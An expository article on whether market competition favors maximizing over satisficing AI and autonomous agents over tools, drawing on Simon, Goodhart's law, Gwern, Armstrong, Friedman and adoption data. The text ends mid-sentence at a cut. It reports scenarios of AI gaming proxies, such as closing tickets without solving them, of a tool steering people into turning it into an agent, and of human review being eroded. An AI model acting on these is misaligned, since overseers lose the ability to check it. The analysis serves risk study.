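# Economic selection for maximizers over satisficers in AI systems

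## Maximizing, satisficing and economic selection

In the study of AI risk, a maximizer is an agent that looks for the option that scores highest on its objective. A satisficer stops searching once it finds an option that meets its aspiration level, the threshold above which an outcome counts as good enough. Some writers would prefer that people build satisficers, but a common reply is that economic selection would work against them. Economic selection is the process by which some designs or firms spread and others disappear, through purchase, training, copying, growth or bankruptcy. If that process favors maximizers, satisficers will become less common however safe they are. The dispute goes back to an older one in economics about whether competition forces firms to maximize profit.

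The case for restraint starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. An AI agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for, usually has to judge it by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A company with an AI help desk, for example, might count closed tickets as a proxy for solved problems. Under modest pressure to raise the count, the agent probably solves more problems, but under heavy pressure it may close tickets without solving them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, a pattern now called Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the failure can come without warning, because weak optimization may stay within the range where proxy and goal move together while strong optimization pushes beyond it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application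 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal in what the paper calls the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form, which long tails make more likely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize general-purpose AI, since nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. This argument is precautionary, because it rests on ignorance of the discrepancy's shape.

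Mild optimization covers designs, including satisficing, that are meant to limit how hard an agent pursues a goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops one such design in detail. The agent has several evaluation metrics and a set of acceptable values for them. It uses a model of its environment to calculate a policy whose expected totals fall inside that set, and it chooses among the acceptable possibilities by performance and safety criteria. It never combines the metrics into a single number to maximize.

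Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI is a competitive industry and "lazy" AI is not the best way to make a profit in it. They write that users want an AI that works hard on their requests, while the company wants one that thinks well and keeps users engaged. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects corporations with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. He also expects agents with weak constraints to outperform agents with strict ones, because weakly constrained agents have more options. A related argument is that AI that acts will replace AI that only advises. However, many firms and managers settle for good enough and stay in business.

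### Simon's definition

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Standard theory assumed an agent who could attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank them and pick the action with the best prospects. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler value function *V*, with *V(s)* = 1 if the outcome *s* is satisfactory and *V(s)* = 0 if it is not. In his example, a person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory, which makes $15,000 the aspiration level. The agent examines alternatives in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one.

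The level can move. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so that a search which starts out too ambitious can still end. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, boil the procedure down to three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an alternative meets or exceeds it, and take that one.
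3. If none does so within a fixed period, adjust the level and go back to searching.

Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried a satisficing procedure on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are very satisfactory. One of his answers was that a two-valued function may be a fair approximation where extra money quickly loses its value to the seller. Another was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must respond to each before seeing the next.

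Suppose that five offers for the house arrive, one a week, of $13,000, $14,500, $16,000, $25,000 and $15,500, and that every buyer keeps the offer open. A satisficer with an aspiration level of $15,000 sells in the third week for $16,000 and never hears of the fourth buyer. A maximizer waits for all five offers and sells for $25,000. The maximizer gets $9,000 more but waits two weeks longer, so the satisficer ends up with more money if each week of waiting costs more than $4,500. The order of the offers also matters. If the $25,000 offer had come first, both would have sold at that price, but the satisficer would have sold four weeks sooner.

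### Three meanings of "satisficing"

Suppose now that each offer lapses at the end of its week. A seller who wants the highest price can no longer collect all five offers and go back to the best, so they have to set a threshold for accepting an offer without knowing what will come later. The maximizer then starts to behave like a satisficer. The term "satisficer" can refer to an agent with a rule for stopping a search, a utility function that is flat above some threshold, or a goal that is limited in scope or time. An agent can have any of these properties and still maximize in another respect.

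In the appendix to his paper, Simon describes a seller who knows the probability distribution of future offers and sets an acceptance price for each day to maximize the expected sale price. The resulting rule is to take an offer if it beats what the seller could expect by waiting. The seller searches by satisficing, and doing so maximizes the expected sale price. Artinger and colleagues point out that the optimal solutions to search problems often take the form of a satisficing rule. Simon thought most people could not do this calculation, because it requires virtually complete information about later offers. A real seller instead starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts.

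Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it has made at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise. A tenth paperclip is worth nothing to it. But an agent that maximizes expected utility still prefers a plan with a 99.99 percent chance of success to one with a 99.9 percent chance, so it has a reason to keep checking its work and guarding against mishaps. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent of this kind obsessively counting the paperclips it already has. Artinger and colleagues note that, in economic terms, maximizing a step-shaped utility function is the same computation as maximizing the probability of success.

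That agent, whose utility is capped at nine paperclips, differs from one that is content once the *expected* number of paperclips reaches nine. A commenter on Armstrong's post illustrated the difference with a gamble that has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the second agent would find the gamble acceptable, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. The capped agent would refuse the gamble and make nine paperclips.

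An AI system can maximize even when its goal is limited. A chess program's goal ends with the game and concerns only the board, but the program can still look for the highest-rated move on every turn instead of stopping at one that is good enough. Many commercial tasks are similarly limited. Hendrycks imagines companies telling their AI agents to fix the bugs in an operating system or plan a new marketing campaign, and an agent could pursue either job very aggressively.

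These differences change what the economic objection has to show. A buyer who sees only the sale price cannot tell Simon's calculating seller from any other successful seller, and has reason to avoid aspiration levels that are too low, but not stopping rules in general. A limited goal is no drawback to a buyer who wanted only that one job done. A cap on utility matters only to a principal who would have paid for the surplus. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of an AI as "lazy" blurs some of these cases, because an AI that stops once it has fully met a request has done everything it was asked to do.

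Another objection to satisficers does not depend on markets. Armstrong argues that a self-improving satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer because that would be an easy way to reach its target, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that a lazy superintelligence might build a harder-working one to do its job. These arguments concern whether a design stays stable once it is built, while economic selection affects whether anyone builds, buys or keeps it.

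### How economic selection works

Selection requires three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, and Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already named innovation, imitation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of mutation, heredity and natural selection. AI systems can meet the conditions through at least four channels, and a design that does badly in one may do well in another.

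The most direct form of economic selection is choice by principals, as when a company compares several agents and pays for one of them. This choice affects which agents exist only if they differ in some way the company can detect and sales lead the seller to supply more of the same. Copying a successful agent is easy. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) notes that many organizations can adopt a successful AI system at once, whereas human careers offer a finite number of promotions. It also notes that AI performance is often easier to quantify than a person's. This makes it easier to choose between agents, but on the basis of whatever the company measures, and Hendrycks warns that merely appearing useful can also get a product adopted.

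Developers select earlier, when they train and release models. Training adjusts a model toward a better score on an objective function, and the developer then decides which versions to release. Models vary in their parameter settings, data and designs, new models copy parts of old ones, and differences in score make some models more successful than others. The process continues after release. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how other firms can fine-tune commercial models for their own purposes and how anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. The paper treats the effect of competition on the kinds of agents people train and deploy as an important question that economists have the tools to answer.

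Maier and colleagues give reasons to doubt that training must produce maximizers, even though it is a form of maximization. The ideal solution may lie outside what the model can represent, the training data are a finite sample of the world, and the training algorithm stops short of the best available answer. All three errors occur in practice, so the trained model almost surely fails to optimize the objective its developer set. Strong selection for a high score can therefore produce an agent that does not itself try to maximize the score.

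Selection can also happen without anyone going out of business, because users copy one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 people who run AI assistants with little supervision, and the less successful imitate the more successful. They can tell each other which model they use, what general attitude they asked it to adopt and roughly how satisfied they are, but not what strategy the assistant follows, which is usually opaque even to its owner. This kind of imitation requires visible differences in success, but it can also spread hidden traits, so a user who copies a profitable set-up may acquire a maximizer or a satisficer without knowing which. The paper identifies where such copying tends to lead but does not forecast how fast real users would get there.

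Bankruptcy is the harshest channel of selection, but avoiding it may take less than people assume. Alchian's central point was that firms need positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits. He compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. Any profit or resources beyond what a firm needs to survive are slack, which allows it not to maximize. How much slack it has depends on its rivals. Alchian also showed that survival need not reflect anyone's intentions. If travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random and only one road has gasoline stations, only the travelers on that road will still be moving after a while.

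In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty AI agents, all using the same language model with different standing instructions, and set them arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions they made by rewriting those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they wrote. There, selection favored agents that did less work. The amount of text fell by about half, and accuracy dropped from 37 to 10 percent. The researchers never told the agents how payment worked, so no agent was trying to maximize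 its earnings in either market.

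## Why tool AI is expected to give way to agent AI

A tool AI produces information or recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself, without approval of each step. Holden Karnofsky (2012) drew this distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-led, did not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected an advanced AI to be an agent that maximizes a utility function, so it worked on making that function safe. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked the easier option of building a tool AI.

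Karnofsky's example of tool AI was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for Google Maps to trick the driver, because it does not act to increase any overall quantity.

He described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a set of data *D*. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including what *A* would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, while the agent executes *A*. Programmers could therefore turn most agents into tools by replacing the instruction to execute with an instruction to report. A tool in this sense is not necessarily a satisficer, because it can search as hard as any maximizer for the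 highest-scoring option and leave the person who reads the answer to exercise restraint.

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun rival teams. He did not dispute this, but replied that anyone reckless enough to do it would also ignore theories about making agents safe, so the right response was to stop them with security measures. His reply does not address what ordinary buyers would do, since they have no interest in power and only want a job done.

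### The cost of a person in the loop

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern, argues that those buyers will choose agents too. Its economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the slower steps come to take up most of the time.

Suppose that an AI takes 10 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another 10 minutes to review it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 20 minutes only to 11. Even an instantaneous AI could not bring it below 10. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by dropping the review:

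| AI's working time | Total with review | Total without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 101 times |

Gwern adds that a gain of this kind may justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half the delay, improving the program could at most double the overall speed, which would be a severe disadvantage against faster rivals. Firms therefore keep most people out of the trading process. Gwern finds it unsurprising that Knight Capital suffered heavy losses, since people may struggle to find a fault and intervene in time.

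Reviewers can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the program did most of the playing, and people who were not grandmasters contributed a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and the person's job shrank largely to preparing openings. Chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well, though, because the program aims to win, which is exactly what the team wants, so there is no gap between proxy and goal for a person to notice.

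The third case is the US Air Force, which had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones. Gwern cites signs that operational pressure was leading the pilots it had to approve decisions without really checking them. The Pentagon had insisted that it would always keep a person in the decision, but by 2019 its papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterward. A system whose overseer approves everything still meets the definition of tool AI, but the overseer no longer acts as a check, so an organization can drift from tools to agents without deciding to.

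People ask for directions because they want to arrive, and many would prefer a car that takes them there. Gwern concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. Gwern acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow or even stop adoption, but argues that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there.

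The strength of the pressure depends on the kind of review. A company that checked one decision in ten would cut the average for the one-minute AI from 11 minutes to 2. It could also pay for more reviewers to keep decisions from queuing. And many buyers don't need fast responses. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use or on trial. Two-thirds of the systems with data on response time could take minutes or longer to respond. The interviewed teams reported that agents this slow were still ten times faster than people. For such buyers, reviewers' wages probably matter more than the delay, and 72 percent of practitioners gave fewer hours of human work as a reason for using agents.

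### Learning by acting

Gwern also claims, more ambitiously, that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute and what to find out next should learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever data people give it.

Suppose a system has to learn the temperature at which a machine part fails, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If people supply test results at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand. If it can choose the temperatures, ten tests are enough, because it can test 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

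Some things are hard to learn without acting. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long sequence of precise motions. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games and then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level. Self-play exposed it to positions and tactics that the human games never contained.

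Much of Gwern's evidence, however, concerns choices that have no direct effect outside the computer. The essay treats a neural network as exercising agency when it chooses which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on or even how to design another network. A system could make all these choices and still only display an answer, so it would remain a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Experiments on the outside world fit the definition less easily, but Karnofsky had provided for them. A tool could gather data through a fixed set of safe actions and propose anything further to a person. Over time, its developers could remove review steps that had proved unnecessary. This approach keeps most of the benefit for learning but slows the learning down, so the dispute is again about the cost of review.

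Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is a tool at all. Google profits from the program's use and advertising, and Gwern assumes that it constantly tests variations of the program on users. So many drivers follow the routes that they change the traffic the program then measures. The essay calls Google Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function, whatever its designers intended. Each driver can ignore the route, but Google selects the system for its effect on all drivers together, which no driver reviews.

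### The superset argument

The essay includes what it calls a trivial proof that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent can behave just like a tool by taking no action except communicating. Let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, *A* the set open to an agent and *V*(*π*) the value of following policy *π*. Since *A* contains *T*, the highest *V* in *A* is at least as high as in *T*. The best agent therefore ties with the best tool where action is useless and does better where action helps.

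The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policy in each set, and training may not find the best policy. According to Gwern, the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and enough time to make up for its losses from exploring. Neither condition is certain to hold in practice. Suppose an agent could save a shop $10 a day by ordering stock on its own, but would waste $2,000 on bad orders while it learned. The shop would break even after 200 days, so if it expected to replace the system sooner, it should keep the tool.

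Mistakes also cost more when nobody screens for them. Suppose review costs $2 per action and catches one harmful error per thousand actions. Dropping it saves money only if the average error does less than $2,000 of harm. Errors in formatting documents would fall well below that threshold, but errors in making payments might not.

The proof also assumes that *V* is what the principal wants. If *V* is only a proxy, a wider choice of actions gives the agent more ways to raise the score without achieving the goal. Being unable to act can also be an advantage, because people may trust a system with their bank records only if it cannot spend their money. The proof therefore holds for an ideal agent and an ideal tool when learning is free, *V* is the right measure and people treat the two the same, but real buyers choose under other conditions.

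Armstrong, who argued that satisficers might turn themselves into maximizers, made a similar argument about tools in another forum post, *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might instead lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

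Commenters objected that a tool instructed to do something finite and stop would not create an agent. The reply was that a tool could suggest a plan that creates an agent and then stop. The discussion did not settle how far this toy case applies to real systems, and a person would still have to adopt the plan before anything happened. One commenter asked how to keep people from gradually making a tool more of an agent, since each step seems like a good idea at the time. This gradual route does not require the tool to scheme, and it is easier to check against experience.

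### Agents without long-range goals

Even if agents replace tools, they need not pursue long-term goals. A person could decide each morning what an AI should do, and the AI could plan only as far as that evening. It would be an agent, since nobody would approve its individual steps, and it could be extremely useful. But it would have little reason to gather resources for next year or to guard against being replaced next week. This would not make it safe, because a powerful system could do a great deal of damage in a day.

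The economic argument requires that the person and the AI *together* pursue the person's goals effectively, but it does not establish how much of the long-range planning the AI has to do. Training may also favor short horizons. To learn by trial and error how to run a company, a system would need many complete attempts at being a chief executive, which would take far too long to collect. However, once an AI is much more capable than the person it works for, that person has the same reason to hand over long-range decisions as short-range ones.

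An agent could also imitate a person instead of searching for the action with the highest score. But a person who pursues goals will do so in unfamiliar situations too, so an imitator may have to learn to pursue goals to predict what the person would do there.

Another reply to Gwern is that agents are useful, but most of their intelligence comes from learning to predict static data. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge fixed collection. OpenAI used nearly all the computation for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, on this stage, then turned the predictor into a helpful assistant with a little further training. On this view, tools and agents complement each other by specializing in different parts of the work.

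This weakens the claim that agents learn better, since much of the model's ability came from data it did not choose. It weakens the economic claim much less. If a small addition can turn a predictor into an agent, anyone who has the predictor can make the agent cheaply. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an earlier model that had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also proposes dividing the work among a comprehensive set of AI services, rather than giving it to the single utility-directed agent that studies of superintelligence usually assume. According to Gwern, Drexler argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

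### From agents to maximizers

None of these arguments shows that maximizers beat satisficers. Whether a system acts without approval is one question, and whether it keeps looking for the highest-scoring option is another. A program that finds flights could combine them in four ways:

| | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool AI** | Compares every flight and shows the traveler the cheapest | Shows the traveler the first flight it finds under $300 |
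| **Agent AI** | Compares every flight and books the cheapest | Books the first flight it finds under $300 |

Gwern predicts on economic grounds that travelers will stop wanting to approve the booking. Concluding that they will also want the cheapest flight requires further premises. Travelers have to value paying less than the aspiration level, here a fare of $300, and be able to tell that the maximizer delivers those savings. The savings also have to outweigh the extra searching and the added risk that pursuing a low fare aggressively produces a trip nobody would want.

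In some respects the case for agents favors satisficers. Without a human reviewer, the AI's own search causes all of the delay, so a buyer in a hurry has reason to want an agent that stops early. Gwern describes neural networks that adjust how long they compute on each problem. A network trained only to reduce its errors would use all the time available, so designers also penalize each extra round of computation, and the network learns to stop once it has a good answer. Like Simon's calculating seller, it maximizes by following a stopping rule.

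YouTube is a better example for those who expect maximizers to win. It replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to the rewards that follow them. The new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users toward a different state instead of recommending what was familiar. Because YouTube earns more from every additional hour of viewing, it has no obvious aspiration level, the point at which a satisficer would stop seeking more.

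The change from tools to agents also makes the choice between maximizers and satisficers more important. If a maximizing tool proposes the cheapest flight and it involves two nights in an airport, the traveler can pick another. If a maximizing agent can buy the ticket without asking, only its design or the limits on what it may do can prevent the purchase.

### The record to late 2026

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Early coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot were tools that suggested the next piece of code for the programmer to accept, change or reject. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) describes newer systems that add features, run code and submit finished changes across a whole project. It cites OpenAI's figure that one such agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026.

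Coding agents spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and Matricon (2026) date the agents' emergence to the first half of 2025. They searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that coding agents leave and estimated that 22 to 29 percent had adopted them. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 12,794 projects started after late August 2025. They conservatively estimated that 72 percent of these had adopted agents, compared with 26 percent of the older projects. Agents had helped with more than a fifth of the recorded code changes in 41 percent of the newer projects, compared with 21 percent of the older ones.

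Many of the newer projects are about AI agents themselves, so they are not a fair sample of all programming. The traces also cannot show how closely anyone supervised the work. Still, adoption on this scale within about a year is what one would expect from Gwern's argument.

The survey by Pan and colleagues, which covers 26 fields from April to November 2025, shows that many organizations preferred to keep agents under close human control. Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83 percent preferred agents to ordinary software or human workers. But 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and teams deliberately gave up capability to keep control. Reliability was their biggest problem. Even agents that served outside customers typically assisted an expert, who made the final check. Pan and colleagues caution against generalizing the percentages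 to the whole industry, since many respondents probably came from their own professional networks.

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give it more autonomy than new users do, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, a user has to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had largely stopped approving each action and instead watched the agent and intervened. Some of the difference between the groups may arise because people who trust the agent from the start are more likely to keep using it.

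The median length of these turns, the stretches in which the agent works before it stops, was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, something other than capability held users back, though it may just have been unfamiliarity.

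Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. This fits the argument that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. The drop is worrying if mistakes are hardest to spot in complex tasks. The figures are approximate, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see customers' later checks.

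Users of coding agents have kept more control over planning than over execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. This resembles a person setting an agent's work for the day, except that the agent usually returned for instructions much sooner.

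People who knew more about the task let the agent do more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. The study leaves out agents running without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much autonomy people grant. This evidence suggests that people are approving individual steps less often, roughly as Gwern predicted, but there is much weaker evidence that they are letting agents choose the goals.

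### A tool economy and an agent economy

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND, estimates how much an economy could gain by letting AI act. It compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace them. Let *Y* be output, *K* capital, *A* the level of technology and *H* the number of human workers. In Tool World:

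*Y* = *K*⁰·³⁵ (*AH*)⁰·⁶⁵

In Agent World, *N* agents join the workforce, each worth *ω* human workers:

*Y* = *K*⁰·³⁵ [*A*(*H* + *ωN*)]⁰·⁶⁵

If capital and technology stay fixed, doubling the effective workforce raises output by about 57 percent. In Tool World the workforce grows only as fast as the population, by less than 1 percent a year. AI contributes by making human researchers more productive, which raises *A*. In Agent World companies can add workers by buying computing hardware. The agents can also do research themselves, and after a certain date their number can grow faster than the amount of hardware.

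Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World. The average gap of 3.8 percentage points was higher than the median of 2.6 because a minority of runs produced explosive growth. By 2045 the agent economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy. Tool World did better in about 2 percent of runs, in which agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. Growth improved only marginally when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and the large gains came when their share passed 90 percent.

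Sytsma calls the overall result unsurprising, since the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by population growth. The model also assumes that agents are safe, can substitute perfectly for people and are each worth between one and ten workers, and that the transition causes no disruption. The figures are therefore an upper bound on the incentive to adopt agents.

Even so, the incentive to switch to agents is not overwhelming for society as a whole. Sytsma calculates that safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP would justify staying with tools until 2045, depending on the decision-maker's risk aversion. A single company faces a different choice because it would keep much of the profit from switching, while any added danger would fall mostly on other people.

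Sytsma's equations represent an agent only as an amount of labor, so a satisficing agent that did as much useful work as a maximizing one would have the same *ω* and produce the same growth. The extra 3.8 points come from letting AI act, whether or not it is a maximizer.

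## Why competition is expected to reward maximizing AI

Gwern's argument explains why buyers would stop approving an agent's every step. The case for maximizers needs a further claim, that an agent which never settles does more useful work than one which does. In its strongest form the case has four steps:

1. Principals pay for results and care little how an agent gets them.
2. An agent that stops at "good enough" misses results that a maximizer would have found.
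3. Firms whose agents keep looking gain customers and capital, and other firms copy them.
4. Satisficing designs therefore make up a shrinking share of the AI in use.

Competition can produce maximizers even if nobody wants one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) makes a similar point about AI systems that plan. If people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Likewise, a company that only wants to lower its costs may end up with a maximizer because that was the cheapest way to do it.

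### Paying for results

Some sellers of AI have moved toward charging for results. In May 2025, the software company Salesforce (2025) offered its business agents at $0.10 per action. It now also sells a customer-service agent for which it charges only when the agent resolves an issue from start to finish without human help. An industry analyst quoted in the 2025 announcement found that most businesses still preferred to buy technology by license, although interest in paying for outcomes was rising.

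When a seller charges per resolution, an excellent answer earns no more than an adequate one, so the seller has no reason to want a maximizer for any single inquiry. Across all inquiries, however, revenue rises with each additional resolution. On Salesforce's own help site, its agents handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70 percent of them. For a paying customer of that size, each further percentage point would mean another 43,000 billable resolutions. But a more competent satisficer could supply those just as well as a maximizer could, so paying for results primarily rewards competence, and rewards maximizing only if it adds something that competence does not.

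### What stopping early costs

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy parts, and suppliers' quotes for a typical order fall evenly between $8,000 and $10,000. A satisficer that accepts the first quote under $9,000 needs two quotes on average and pays an average of $8,500. A maximizer that collects 19 quotes and takes the lowest pays an average of $8,100. It saves $400 on average by collecting 17 more quotes, so it is the better buy as long as each quote costs less than about $23.50. If software can request and read a quote for a few cents, the company has reason to prefer the maximizer.

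However, the satisficer's owner can also change the threshold. If the satisficer accepts only quotes under $8,200, it pays an average of $8,100, the same as the maximizer, and needs only ten quotes on average. The company overpaid because its original threshold was badly chosen. The maximizer's one remaining advantage is that nobody has to know the range of prices to set it up.

This helps satisficers as products but may not help much with safety. If rivals pay $8,100, competition will push the owner to tighten the threshold and keep tightening it as rivals improve. Competition could therefore remove the agent's restraint even though it remains a satisficer by definition, because a sufficiently demanding threshold puts nearly as much pressure on a flawed proxy as maximizing does.

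Buying parts is also an easy case, because the agent can compare options directly. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that harder work, such as developing medical cures, requires more and more initiative, and that a tendency to do useful work is hard to separate from a tendency to persevere. They report, without naming the models, that some AIs acted a bit lazy and that the labs retrained them to push harder.

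Carlsmith gives a related reason to expect planning systems. Designing a successful experiment or selling a profitable product seems to require a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and a way to choose actions whose outcomes score well. This supports planning more than maximizing, because a planner can stop at a plan that scores well enough. Carlsmith also urges caution about inferring what a task requires from how people do it. For instance, it was unclear whether AlphaStar, an AI that played StarCraft, did any high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to demand it.

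### Friedman's selection argument

The claim that maximizers will take over if they get somewhat better results comes from an older argument about firms. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended treating firms as if they maximized profit, even though managers don't solve the equations this would involve. He compared firms to expert billiard players, who don't use formulas to calculate angles. A theory that treats the players as if they did should still predict their shots well, because players who couldn't get much the same results wouldn't be experts.

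Friedman thought competition favors firms that act as if they maximize profit, even if their decisions come from habit or pure chance. When a firm's decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximizer, it prospers and gains resources to expand. Otherwise, it tends to lose resources and can continue only with outside money. He wrote that the hypothesis of profit maximization therefore "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

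The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have almost or completely optimized, through skill or luck, will make the profits they need to survive in the long run. This was an answer to Alchian's observation that firms need only positive profits, which seems to leave room for satisficers.

Blume and Easley describe two ways a less profitable firm might disappear. If it funds its operations from past earnings, repeated losses use them up. If it depends on investors, they can refuse it new money and may withdraw what they have already put in. A company running satisficing agents would face both pressures, but it could escape them by switching to maximizers, which is much easier than replacing a workforce. This selection can't start until at least one company deploys a maximizer.

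Friedman's argument is weaker evidence that competition favors maximizing AI than it first appears, because it concerns what firms do, not how they do it. A firm whose satisficing agents have well-chosen aspiration levels could behave as if it maximized profit, and competition would reward it for that. Carlsmith imagines a company automating its chief executive's planning with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The combined system pursues long-term earnings, although none of its parts does. Market pressure to maximize profit would act on the combined system, so any single part might still be a satisficer.

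### How a small advantage compounds

Friedman's argument depends on growth. The economist Sidney Winter modeled it, first alone and later with Richard Nelson, and argued that profit maximizers eventually dominate because their retained earnings grow fastest.

Suppose that a firm using maximizers and a firm using satisficers start with equal capital, which grows at 5 percent per period for the first and 4 percent for the second. After *t* periods the maximizing firm holds this share of the total:

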